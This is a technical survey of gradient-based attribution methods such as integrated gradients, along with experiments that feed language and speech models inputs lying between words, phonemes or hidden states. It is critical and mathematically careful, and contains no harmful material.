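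### Why a feature that matters can have a zero gradient

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A classifier's probability also flattens as it approaches 1, so small changes to the text can then have almost no effect on it.

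The "or" function from the previous section, min(x₁ + x₂, 1), has this problem with two features. When both are present, their sum exceeds 1, so both gradients are zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to get around these flat regions. One chooses a baseline x′, an input meant to represent the absence of the features, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

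IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and x′ + α(x − x′) is the point that fraction of the way along the line between them. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this line, and xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the feature's change from baseline to input. Their product is the feature's attribution, its share of the credit for the output.

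The attributions add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. To prove it, write g(α) for the output at the point α, apply the chain rule, and integrate:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

For the "or" function, take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The path consists of the points (α, α), where the output is min(2α, 1). Each feature's gradient is 1 until halfway and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. Each feature moves a distance of 1, so its attribution is also 0.5, and the two attributions add up to 1, the full change in output. For the "and" function, max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), the gradients are 0 until halfway and 1 afterwards, so each attribution is again 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore give both functions the same attributions, as Shapley values do.

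Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other paths satisfy completeness too, but one that moves x₁ all the way before moving x₂ would give x₁ all the credit in the "or" function.

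In practice, a computer averages the gradient over a limited number of points. With five evenly spaced points, each feature of the "or" function gets 0.4, so the total is 20 percent too low. With 51 points, each gets 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the true change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can therefore be used to check the arithmetic, but not whether the method divided the credit correctly.

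### Baselines and paths for text

The formula requires inputs that can change gradually, so researchers apply it to words' embeddings instead of the words themselves and add up the attributions of all the numbers in each embedding. The points between a baseline and a word's embedding match no word, so most of the gradients come from off-distribution inputs.

The baseline may not match a word either. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros. They admit that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit. They used this baseline to examine a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The attributions highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for numbers, but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

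Common alternative baselines are the padding token, which fills out short texts, and the mask token, which stands in for the words that models such as BERT learn to guess. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also lists the average of all word embeddings.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their method starts at a word's embedding, picks a nearby word, and adjusts any coordinates that would make the path turn back on its way to the baseline. It then repeats this from that nearby word. They tested it on three models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20 percent of words with the highest attributions.

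With a padding baseline, the new path outperformed the straight line in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST2, a dataset of review sentences, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310 and reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. The shorter distance may not have caused the improvement. The correlation between distance and another of the paper's measures averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations.

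Enguehard (2023) raised a different objection in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, that moving all the words at once can change the sentence's meaning. His method moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and leaves the others in place. He also compared padding and mask baselines. The table shows comprehensiveness for two of his nine combinations, where higher is better.

| Path | BERT on SST2, padding | BERT on SST2, mask | DistilBERT on IMDB, padding | DistilBERT on IMDB, mask |
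|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all words together | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.186 | 0.534 |
| Near real words | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.304 |
| One word at a time | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.585 | 0.564 |

Sanyal and Ren's path, which stays near real words, did better than the straight line with the padding baseline but worse with the mask baseline. For the straight line, changing the baseline made a bigger difference than switching to their path. The number of points mattered much less. On BERT with the mask baseline, going from 50 to 250 points cut the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352.

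Enguehard's method, in the last row, does well because the test removes words, which favours a method that ranks words by the effect of masking each one separately. His method does this when it uses enough points. If only one word moves, completeness makes its attributions add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Enguehard then divides the totals for all words by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. One extra run per word would therefore give the same ranking without any gradients. The method also fails where single removals fail, since both features of the "or" function get zero.

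Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, proposed another path that stays near real words and reported that it beat existing methods on almost all their measures. Many current language models have no mask token to use as a baseline, because they learn to predict the next word rather than hidden ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still uses a zero baseline, with 50 points along the path, to find which words lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use.

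*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an attribution is valid only if the model's training covered the altered inputs the attribution depends on. A mask baseline meets this standard in BERT, but a zero baseline in an ordinary chatbot does not. Even in BERT, though, training did not include the points between the mask and a word.

### Hidden states and circuits

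The same formula works for numbers inside the network. Researchers use it to look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Patching every connection separately takes one run for each, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections at about 10,000 even in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from a few runs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, gives the estimate for a connection from component u to component v as

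(aᵤ − aᵤ′) · ∂m/∂aᵥ

where aᵤ and aᵤ′ are the outputs of u on the original and altered prompts, aᵥ is the input of v, and m is a measure such as the logit difference. The gradient comes from the original prompt, so the estimate is too small if m is flat there. A version with integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the line between the two prompts' embeddings. Its baseline is a real prompt, which avoids the choice between zeros, padding and masks.

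Redundancy in attention can also hide a token's effect. When a model attends less to one token, softmax shifts weight to others, and the output barely changes if these carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reduces the resulting cancellation between gradients by spreading the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass.

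Averaging gradients along a path is not always worth the extra computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". They compared integrated gradients, which they computed with ten backward passes, to RelP, which needs only one and treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to average values and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained. RelP did better in almost all set-ups, and about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly the whole difference.

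The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes using integrated gradients to find neurons that process the supplied text, then reweighting them so that the model follows that text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores by training. At each step, the method chooses at random how many components to keep, moves the rest towards their values on an altered prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the original answer. If t runs from 0 at the altered prompt to 1 at the original, the expected scores after the first step of plain gradient descent are approximately proportional to weighted integrated gradients minus their average. The weight at each point is 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle of the path and zero at the ends. Further training can then correct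 the scores.

This method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve that plots the circuit's logit difference between right and wrong answers, as a fraction of the full model's, against circuit size. Circuits that always matched the full model would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit differences are much larger than the full model's. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure of how often circuits, especially small ones, give the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. On that measure, their standard method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and scored slightly lower for others.

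### An impossibility theorem

Many users want to learn from an attribution how changing a feature would change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that is both complete and linear can guarantee an answer. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

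The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline has some chance of falling outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that behave in a given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

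Suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near its current value. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising a rising function in the worst case, and sensitivity the same for a falling one. Any rule based only on the attributions then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Two functions of a single feature can give it the same attribution even though a small increase in the input raises one output and lowers the other. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function is f(x) = x. The other rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases.

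The problem extends beyond specially constructed functions. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections, but did not test language models, and checked whether attributions predicted the effects of small changes. Integrated gradients and SHAP were near chance in almost all experiments. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

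Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that the theorem concerns the worst case among many possible models and that training may favour better-behaved ones, though the experiments make this hard to assume. A better defence is that the method has a different purpose, which is to divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the features. Completeness is a sensible requirement for that, even though a feature with an attribution of 0.5 may have no effect when removed alone, as in the "or" function.

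If a feature's attribution is nonzero, the output depends on that feature somewhere along the path, because otherwise all its gradients would be zero. For text, that dependence may occur at an embedding that matches no word. Positive and negative gradients can cancel, so a feature with zero attribution may still affect the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. The theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution because its scores only rank components, so their total has no meaning. This does not guarantee that the ranking is right.

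*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions. Two equally good models can rely on correlated features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both models can't be faithful to both.

### Faithfulness tests on language models

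Most tests of attributions remove or keep the highest-scoring tokens and measure the effect on the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because a poor result may come from the attribution, the model, or the unnatural input that the removal creates. Results also vary widely with the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and combined two measures into a total, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 61.61 on SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, but only 14.57 on a set of facts called Known 1000 and 11.12 on IMDb film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment. The paper's own method scored highest on all three.

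In long generated answers, the prompt can also influence a late token indirectly, through the tokens the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these indirect influences. On two datasets, with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, this improved all five underlying attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average and at most 30 percent.

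The details of a test can change which method ranks highest. In *ICE* (2026), rankings depended on how the test altered the input, and also varied between models and languages. For the model LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4 percent and attention weights 59.6 percent, while for a Qwen model in German, attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7 to 80.4 percent. Other tests hide parts of tokens at random, with the amount depending on each token's score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that this makes comparisons unfair, because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. It rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount.

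Another kind of test changes the model's internal features instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Strengthening or weakening a feature shows how much it affects the output and in which direction. Integrated gradients attributions correlated with the size of these effects at 0.26 to 0.28. Their correlation with the direction was −0.05 in the linear version of the experiment and not significant in the nonlinear one. In the linear version, the weights of a simple probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

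## Feeding a model inputs that lie between words

Integrated gradients uses embeddings that match no word, but only to compute attributions. Researchers can also give a model these in-between inputs and study its answers. If gradually changing the embedding of "apples" into that of "bananas" changes the answer to one question but not another, the difference between the two words affects only the first answer.

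The idea predates today's language models. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) trained autoencoders, networks that compress a sentence into one vector and then reconstruct it. They decoded points along the path between two sentences' vectors. In a plain autoencoder, the path from a sentence about buying groceries to one about horses included "horses are to buy any groceries". A variational autoencoder, which maps each sentence to a region, produced coherent sentences. Its training keeps the regions close to one shared bell-shaped distribution, so the decoder also learns to handle points between sentences. *Optimus* (2020), a later version built from pretrained language models, interpolated between "the little girl plays with the toys" and "there are children watching a train", and produced "the children are playing in the playground" at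 the halfway point.

Ordinary language models get no such training, but they can process any vector of the right size. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses this to create training examples by averaging the embeddings of two texts and prompting a model to copy the result.

### Tokens that last less than one step

The most detailed study of inputs that lie between words is *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, by Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025). They treat a sentence as a function of time in which each token normally lasts for one unit, then change how long some tokens last, without retraining the model.

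Recall that attention gives each position a weighted mix of what the earlier positions hold. Let aₛ be the score of token s, which measures how well it matches what the current position is looking for, and let vₛ be the vector that token s contributes. The mix is

y = Σ exp(aₛ) · vₛ / Σ exp(aₛ)

with both sums over all tokens up to the current one. To make time continuous, Marro and colleagues replace the sums with integrals:

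y = ∫ exp(a(τ)) · v(τ) dτ / ∫ exp(a(τ)) dτ

While token s lasts, a and v stay constant, so its part of each integral is a constant multiplied by the token's duration dₛ. The integrals become sums again:

y = Σ dₛ · exp(aₛ) · vₛ / Σ dₛ · exp(aₛ)

If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. And because dₛ = exp(ln dₛ),

dₛ · exp(aₛ) = exp(aₛ + ln dₛ)

Setting a token's duration to dₛ therefore adds ln dₛ to its attention score. Halving the duration subtracts 0.69, and cutting it to a tenth subtracts 2.30. Marro and colleagues also reposition each token at the sum of the durations before it, so that shortened tokens leave no gaps.

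*Prune-and-Merge* (2026) uses the same formula to speed up image models. It merges similar patches of a picture and adds the logarithm of the number of merged patches to the score, so the merged token has the same influence as that many identical copies. By the same reasoning, a token with a duration of 2 counts as two copies in attention, and one with a duration of ½ as half a copy.

### Counting shortened apples

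Marro and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a sentence consisting of "apple" repeated four times and asked how many fruits it mentioned. At full duration, the model answered 4. As they shortened the four tokens together, the most likely answer changed to 3, then 2, then 1, although the number of tokens stayed the same.

They repeated this with 200 counting tasks and six models: two versions each of Llama and Gemma, plus Phi-3 and Mistral. For each task, they counted how many different digits became the most likely answer at some duration between 0.1 and 1. If the models responded only to the number of tokens, there would be one such digit per task. On average there were 2.90 times as many. The ratio was about 3.4 to 3.6 in four models, but only 1.95 in Gemma 1 and 1.85 in Mistral.

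Shortening whole sentences had a similar effect. In a story where Alice buys four items in four short sentences, it made Llama 3 answer as if she had bought fewer. Marro and colleagues tested this more broadly by asking how many steps each of 200 how-to tutorials contained. They report 205 percent more distinct answers than a fixed count would give. This figure excludes digits above the number of steps, while the 190 percent for repeated words includes such unexpected digits. The table gives both versions, as multiples of the single answer expected from a fixed count.

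| | All digits | Only digits up to the true count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| Steps in a tutorial | 3.28 | 3.05 |

The last number may be wrong, because the six models' ratios for it average 2.82, which would be 182 percent more, while the averages for the other three entries match their models' results. The conclusion would be the same either way.

A more serious weakness is that the measure ignores the order of the answers and the durations at which they appear. A model that jumped from 4 to 1 and back to 3 would score as well as one that counted down. A stricter test would check whether duration acts like a number of copies, in which case four apples at half duration should give the answer 2, and six should give 3. Shortening unrelated words in the prompt would serve as a control.

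### Why a shorter token might lower the count

A simple calculation shows how a model might arrive at these answers. Most language models put a special start token before the text. Suppose that some attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, gives the start token and each apple the same score. With n apples of duration d, the start token's share of the attention is

1 / (1 + n · d)

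Four full apples leave it a share of 1/5. Two full apples leave it 1/3, and so do four apples at half duration. A later layer that computes the count from this share therefore gets the same count in both cases. Positions don't distinguish the two cases either, since four half-length tokens take up the same space as two full ones.

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, found that small trained models use the start token's share of attention to count. Their one-layer transformers predicted how often each letter occurred in a string of ten. In a model that was 99.9 percent accurate, the start token's share depended on the letter's count. When the researchers varied the start token's contribution continuously, the predicted count changed with it. The details differ from the calculation above because identical letters attracted less attention than different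 ones in this model.

Some ways of counting would not produce the apple result. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a method in which a token attends only to copies of itself. If there are four copies, each gets a quarter of the attention, and an MLP converts 1/4 into 4. Shortening all four equally would still leave each with a quarter, so the answer would still be 4. The apple result therefore suggests that the models compare the apples with something whose duration does not change, or that they use the apples' positions. Nobody has shown which the large models do.

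The experiment with sums is harder to interpret. Marro and colleagues asked Llama 2 13B for the sum of 24 and 13 and shortened the two digits of "13". The predicted first digit changed from 3, as in 37, to 2. They conclude that the model gradually came to treat 13 as a single-digit number, since the answers to 24 + 1 and 24 + 3 both start with 2. They then shortened each of the two numbers in turn in 100 word problems, and kept the 68 percent of cases in which the model originally got the first digit right. In 79 percent of these, the prediction shifted to a digit that fits the single-digit reading, and no unrelated digit ever became the most likely prediction.

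But 24 also starts with 2, so a model that ignored the shortened number would give the same first digit, and this is true of most pairs of numbers. Llama 3 is a partial exception, with only 26 percent, against 77 to 90 percent in the other models. It reads a two-digit number as one token, so it has no separate digits to run together. Its lower figure counts somewhat against the idea that models just ignore short tokens, but Llama 3 also writes two-digit answers as single tokens, so a test based on first digits suits it poorly.

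### Shifting and stretching a sentence

Marro and colleagues also tested two changes to a whole sentence. The first moved every token later by the same amount, up to 10 positions, without changing any token's duration. This had almost no effect on the predictions for three sentences, among them "The capital of France is". The absolute time at which a sentence starts appears irrelevant for these models, at least for shifts of that size.

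This result follows mostly from the models' rotary position embeddings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens and not on where the pair sits in the sequence. GPT-2 is more informative because it learns a separate vector for each position, so nothing in its design guarantees the same result. Its probabilities changed more, but its top prediction stayed the same for moderate shifts.

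The second change stretched or shrank every token by the same factor. Marro and colleagues argue that this should alter the output because it alters the durations, and in their tests it did, in all the models. However, the attention formula does not support their explanation. If we multiply every duration by c, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

Σ c · dₛ · exp(aₛ) · vₛ / Σ c · dₛ · exp(aₛ) = Σ dₛ · exp(aₛ) · vₛ / Σ dₛ · exp(aₛ)

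It cancels, so only relative durations matter. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that a transformer can't count tokens if it has no information about position and every token can attend to every other. Because its attention weights always add up to one, it can detect the proportions of different tokens but not how many there are.

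The observed effect of stretching must therefore have another source, most likely position. Each token's position is the sum of the earlier durations, so doubling all durations also doubles all distances, which rotary embeddings encode. The start token is another possible source. If its duration stayed at 1 while the words' durations changed, the stretching was not uniform and the factor would not fully cancel. One could separate these explanations by changing the durations in the formula while keeping the positions fixed, then doing the reverse. The same test would help with the apples, since shortening them also moved them closer together.

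### Mixtures of apples and bananas

In the other half of their study, Marro and colleagues kept the durations normal and changed the vectors. They replaced a word's embedding with a mixture,

(1 − α) · e(apples) + α · e(bananas)

where e is the embedding and α runs from 0 to 1. When they asked Llama 3 whether the mixture was red, the answer moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was "yes" all the way. Along this path, the difference between the two words is relevant to the question about colour and irrelevant to the question about fruit. Mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" behaved similarly: they were always animals, but whether they meowed depended on α.

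Most surprisingly, when asked for the most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green" near the middle of the path. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas are both often green. Suppose a model gives apples probabilities of 0.5 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.1 for yellow, and gives bananas 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging these gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes green the most likely color even though it was second for both fruits and the model has no concept of anything in between. Comparing the mixture's probabilities with such an average would show whether averaging is enough to explain the result.

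Marro and colleagues made this kind of comparison with yes-or-no questions. For 50 pairs of objects and four properties per pair, they moved in 40 steps from a question about one object to the same question about the other. In 21 percent of usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its two end values. The share was lowest in Gemma 2, at 10 percent, and highest in Llama 3, at 32 percent. An average of the two end values can't fall outside their range, so at least some mixtures have effects of their own.

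The output also changed unevenly along the paths. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope on each path by the output's total range. For a path of length 1, this ratio would be 1 if the output changed at a constant rate, but the average was 6.2. Much of the change happened within a short stretch, as it also does between the stable regions of hidden states.

Research on soft thinking suggests that models often respond to a mixture of tokens as if it were just the most heavily weighted one. In soft thinking, a reasoning model feeds itself a mixture of the likely tokens at each step, weighted by probability, instead of choosing one. Some researchers hoped this would let models follow several lines of thought at once. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this on nearly a million steps that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, produced on competition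 mathematics. The model's next prediction after a mixture was almost the same as after the most likely token alone, and often completely different from its prediction after the second most likely token.

That result could just mean that one token usually had nearly all the weight. So Wu and colleagues also chose steps at which the two highest-weighted tokens led to different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They applied the model's output layer to the hidden states at each layer to see which words ranked highest. Words from both continuations appeared in the first two or three layers. After that, the words came mostly from the heavier token's continuation.

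"Apples" and "bananas" are much closer in meaning than the tokens Wu and colleagues chose, so mixtures of the two words may behave differently. Still, a model that responds mostly to the word with more weight would also classify every mixture as a fruit, and its answer to whether the mixture is red would switch from "yes" to "no" near the middle.

Mixtures can also be off-distribution because of their length. The midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71 percent as long as either. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens. The vector halfway between the mask's embedding and a blend of the four likeliest tokens was shorter than both at 99.4 percent of positions. It was also 60 percent of the way through the angle between them, rather than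 half. An unusual answer to a mixture may therefore be a response to the vector's short length rather than its meaning.

### Continuous language or a smooth function

Marro and colleagues conclude that language models learn an implicitly continuous representation of language, but some of their evidence would look the same if this were false. A transformer is built from continuous operations, so a small enough change to an input vector makes only a small change to the logits. If "yes" has the higher logit for apples and "no" has it for bananas, the two logits must be equal somewhere on the path between those inputs, and the probabilities must pass through intermediate values. This is true of any continuous function, including an untrained network.

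The counts of 3 and 2 between 4 and 1 are better evidence, because continuity does not determine which other answers appear between them. They suggest that the models represent the number of apples by a quantity that can vary gradually, and that duration changes this quantity. But training on whole tokens would be enough to produce such a representation, since a model has to tell two real apples from three. The result is therefore evidence about how the models count, but much weaker evidence that they have a notion of half a word, let alone that they understand all language this way.

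Continuity also does not explain why the model treated every mixture as a fruit, since the probability of "yes" could have dropped midway between the words. Showing that this result depends on what a model has learned would require running the same test on an untrained network or on mixtures of unrelated words.

### Sounds between two phonemes

Speech is a fairer test than text because its in-between inputs are more natural. Speakers often produce a sound between "l" and "r", but no English text contains a word halfway between "apples" and "bananas". Psychologists have long used graded series of such sounds to study human hearing. Listeners tend to hear one category up to some point in the series and the other after it, and the surrounding sounds can shift that point.

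De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) repeated a classic experiment of this kind in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, using Wav2Vec2, a speech model that learns by predicting masked parts of recordings. The sounds came in series of 11, numbered 0 to 10, going from "lih" to "rih". In a version of the model trained to transcribe speech, the more likely of the letters L and R changed from L to R once, near step 5. For some sounds in the middle, a third letter was more likely than both.

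To study the hidden states, they measured how close a sound X was to the clear "r" at one end compared with the clear "l" at the other:

similarity to R = 1 − D(X, R) / (D(X, R) + D(X, L))

D is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. The formula always gives 0 for the clear "l" and 1 for the clear "r". A crossing somewhere in between is therefore not a discovery, and neither is the change from "yes" to "no" between apples and bananas.

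The point where the model switches from L to R can be informative, though. English words can start with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". After a "t", the model switched to R at step 4, and after an "s", only at step 6. So the model classified the same sound in the middle of the series as "r" after "t" and as "l" after "s", as human listeners do. The effect emerged around the fourth transformer layer. A weaker version also appeared in a model trained on recordings without text. It was absent from an untrained network and from one trained on sounds other than speech, so continuity alone can't explain it.

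The sharpness of the boundary is also informative. *Sylber* (2024), which introduces a syllable-based speech model of the same name, used 52 pairs of words such as "ball" and "mall", with 51 steps between each pair. Its index estimates how often one would assign a sound to the wrong word based on the sound's similarity to the two ends. The index is 0 for a perfectly sharp boundary, 0.25 if the similarities change in a straight line, and 0.5 for guessing. The spectrogram, a plain record of which frequencies are present, scored 0.196 and serves as a baseline, which the experiments with text lack. Wav2Vec2 scored 0.174, HuBERT (another widely used speech model) 0.141, and Sylber 0.112, so the trained models made the categories more distinct than they are in the sound itself.

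Effects of context don't appear for every type of sound. Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested Mandarin, in which the pitch of a syllable can change its meaning. They made about 13,700 series of 14 steps between a falling tone and a low one. When the preceding syllable ends on a high pitch, human listeners more often hear an ambiguous syllable as the low tone. In a Wav2Vec2 model trained only on recordings, the preceding tone did not shift the boundary between the two tones at any layer, as measured by the similarity of hidden states. Further training on transcription produced small shifts, but their pattern differed from that of human listeners.

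Results from the probes were more favourable, showing some effect of context in both models. But the probes failed on syllables played alone. Those trained on the transcription model labelled most of these syllables as falling, whatever their pitch. Kirby and colleagues had trained the probes on syllables from whole utterances, so isolated syllables were outside their training distribution. The researchers suggest that tone may be harder than "l" and "r" because pitch also varies with the speaker, the intonation of the sentence and the neighbouring sounds, so a raised or lowered pitch has many other possible explanations.

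## Interpolating between two hidden states

Researchers can interpolate between hidden states instead of the embeddings of two words. They run a model on two real prompts for a layer or so, mix the resulting hidden states, and patch the mixture into a run. As they gradually shift the mixture from one state to the other, the output of most trained language models barely changes for much of the way and then changes abruptly.

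### The procedure

Janiak and colleagues started with prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the hidden state after the first layer at the last position. Call the two states A and B.
2. Choose a number α between 0 and 1 and compute A + α(B − A), the point that fraction of the way from A to B.
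3. Run the model on the first prompt, overwrite A with this point, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Measure the distance between the final hidden state of this run and that of an undisturbed run.
5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

If F(h) is the final hidden state at the last position after patching in h, the distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

The path starts at α = 0 with an ordinary run on the first prompt. At α = 1, the patched run is the same as an ordinary run on the second prompt, because the two prompts share all their earlier tokens and the states at those positions don't depend on later tokens. Only the points between the two ends are therefore artificial.

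The path need not be straight. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the state instead, which keeps its length constant:

h(θ) = ‖A‖ · (cos θ · a + sin θ · u)

Here a is A divided by its length, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to A. If u points along the part of B that is perpendicular to A, the arc reaches B's direction when θ equals the angle between A and B. To end exactly at B, one also changes the length gradually from A's to B's.

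For two states of equal length, the line and the arc pass through the same directions, but the line passes closer to the origin. Its midpoint is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either state, where c is the cosine of the angle between them. For c = 0.42, that is 84 percent. Length matters less than direction because most of these models rescale each vector before attention or an MLP processes it. Length still has some effect, since whatever later layers add is larger relative to a shorter vector.

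### Flat stretches and jumps

Janiak and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts with dissimilar endings and three with similar endings in Qwen2-0.5B. For the dissimilar pairs, such as "very" and "in", the curve was flat near both ends, with one sharp jump between them. The logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way, so the jump included parts of the final state that affect the prediction. For the similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were nearly straight.

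Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of hidden states contains stable regions, and that the output hardly changes within a region but jumps at its boundaries. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

To test this more widely, they took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and ran them through five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, though the sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, so the flat stretches come from training, not just the network's design.

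A sharper average curve could mean that individual boundaries get sharper or that more pairs have a boundary between them. To look at the regions directly, Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three hidden states of OLMo-7B and coloured each point by how close its output was to the outputs of the three states. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, areas of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened. In some planes, one region seemed to split into several, so both explanations may be partly right.

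The regions are large compared with polytopes, the zones of input space in which a ReLU network has the same neurons switched on and computes a single linear function. Qwen2-0.5B has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, but one can still count how many gates change sign between the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, although the output usually jumped only once.

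The evidence that regions correspond to meanings is weaker. Janiak and colleagues sorted random pairs by the steepest slope of their curves. The pairs with the gentlest slopes had the same last token, and those with the steepest had different ones. One of the gentle pairs is a passage about striking up a tune and a passage about selling furniture, both ending in "the". After one layer, the state at the last position is probably still largely the last token's embedding, so A and B would be close together whatever the passages mean. The comparison of "mist" with "dust" is a better test of meaning, but it uses only three pairs, and larger Qwen2 models showed less difference between similar and dissimilar prompts.

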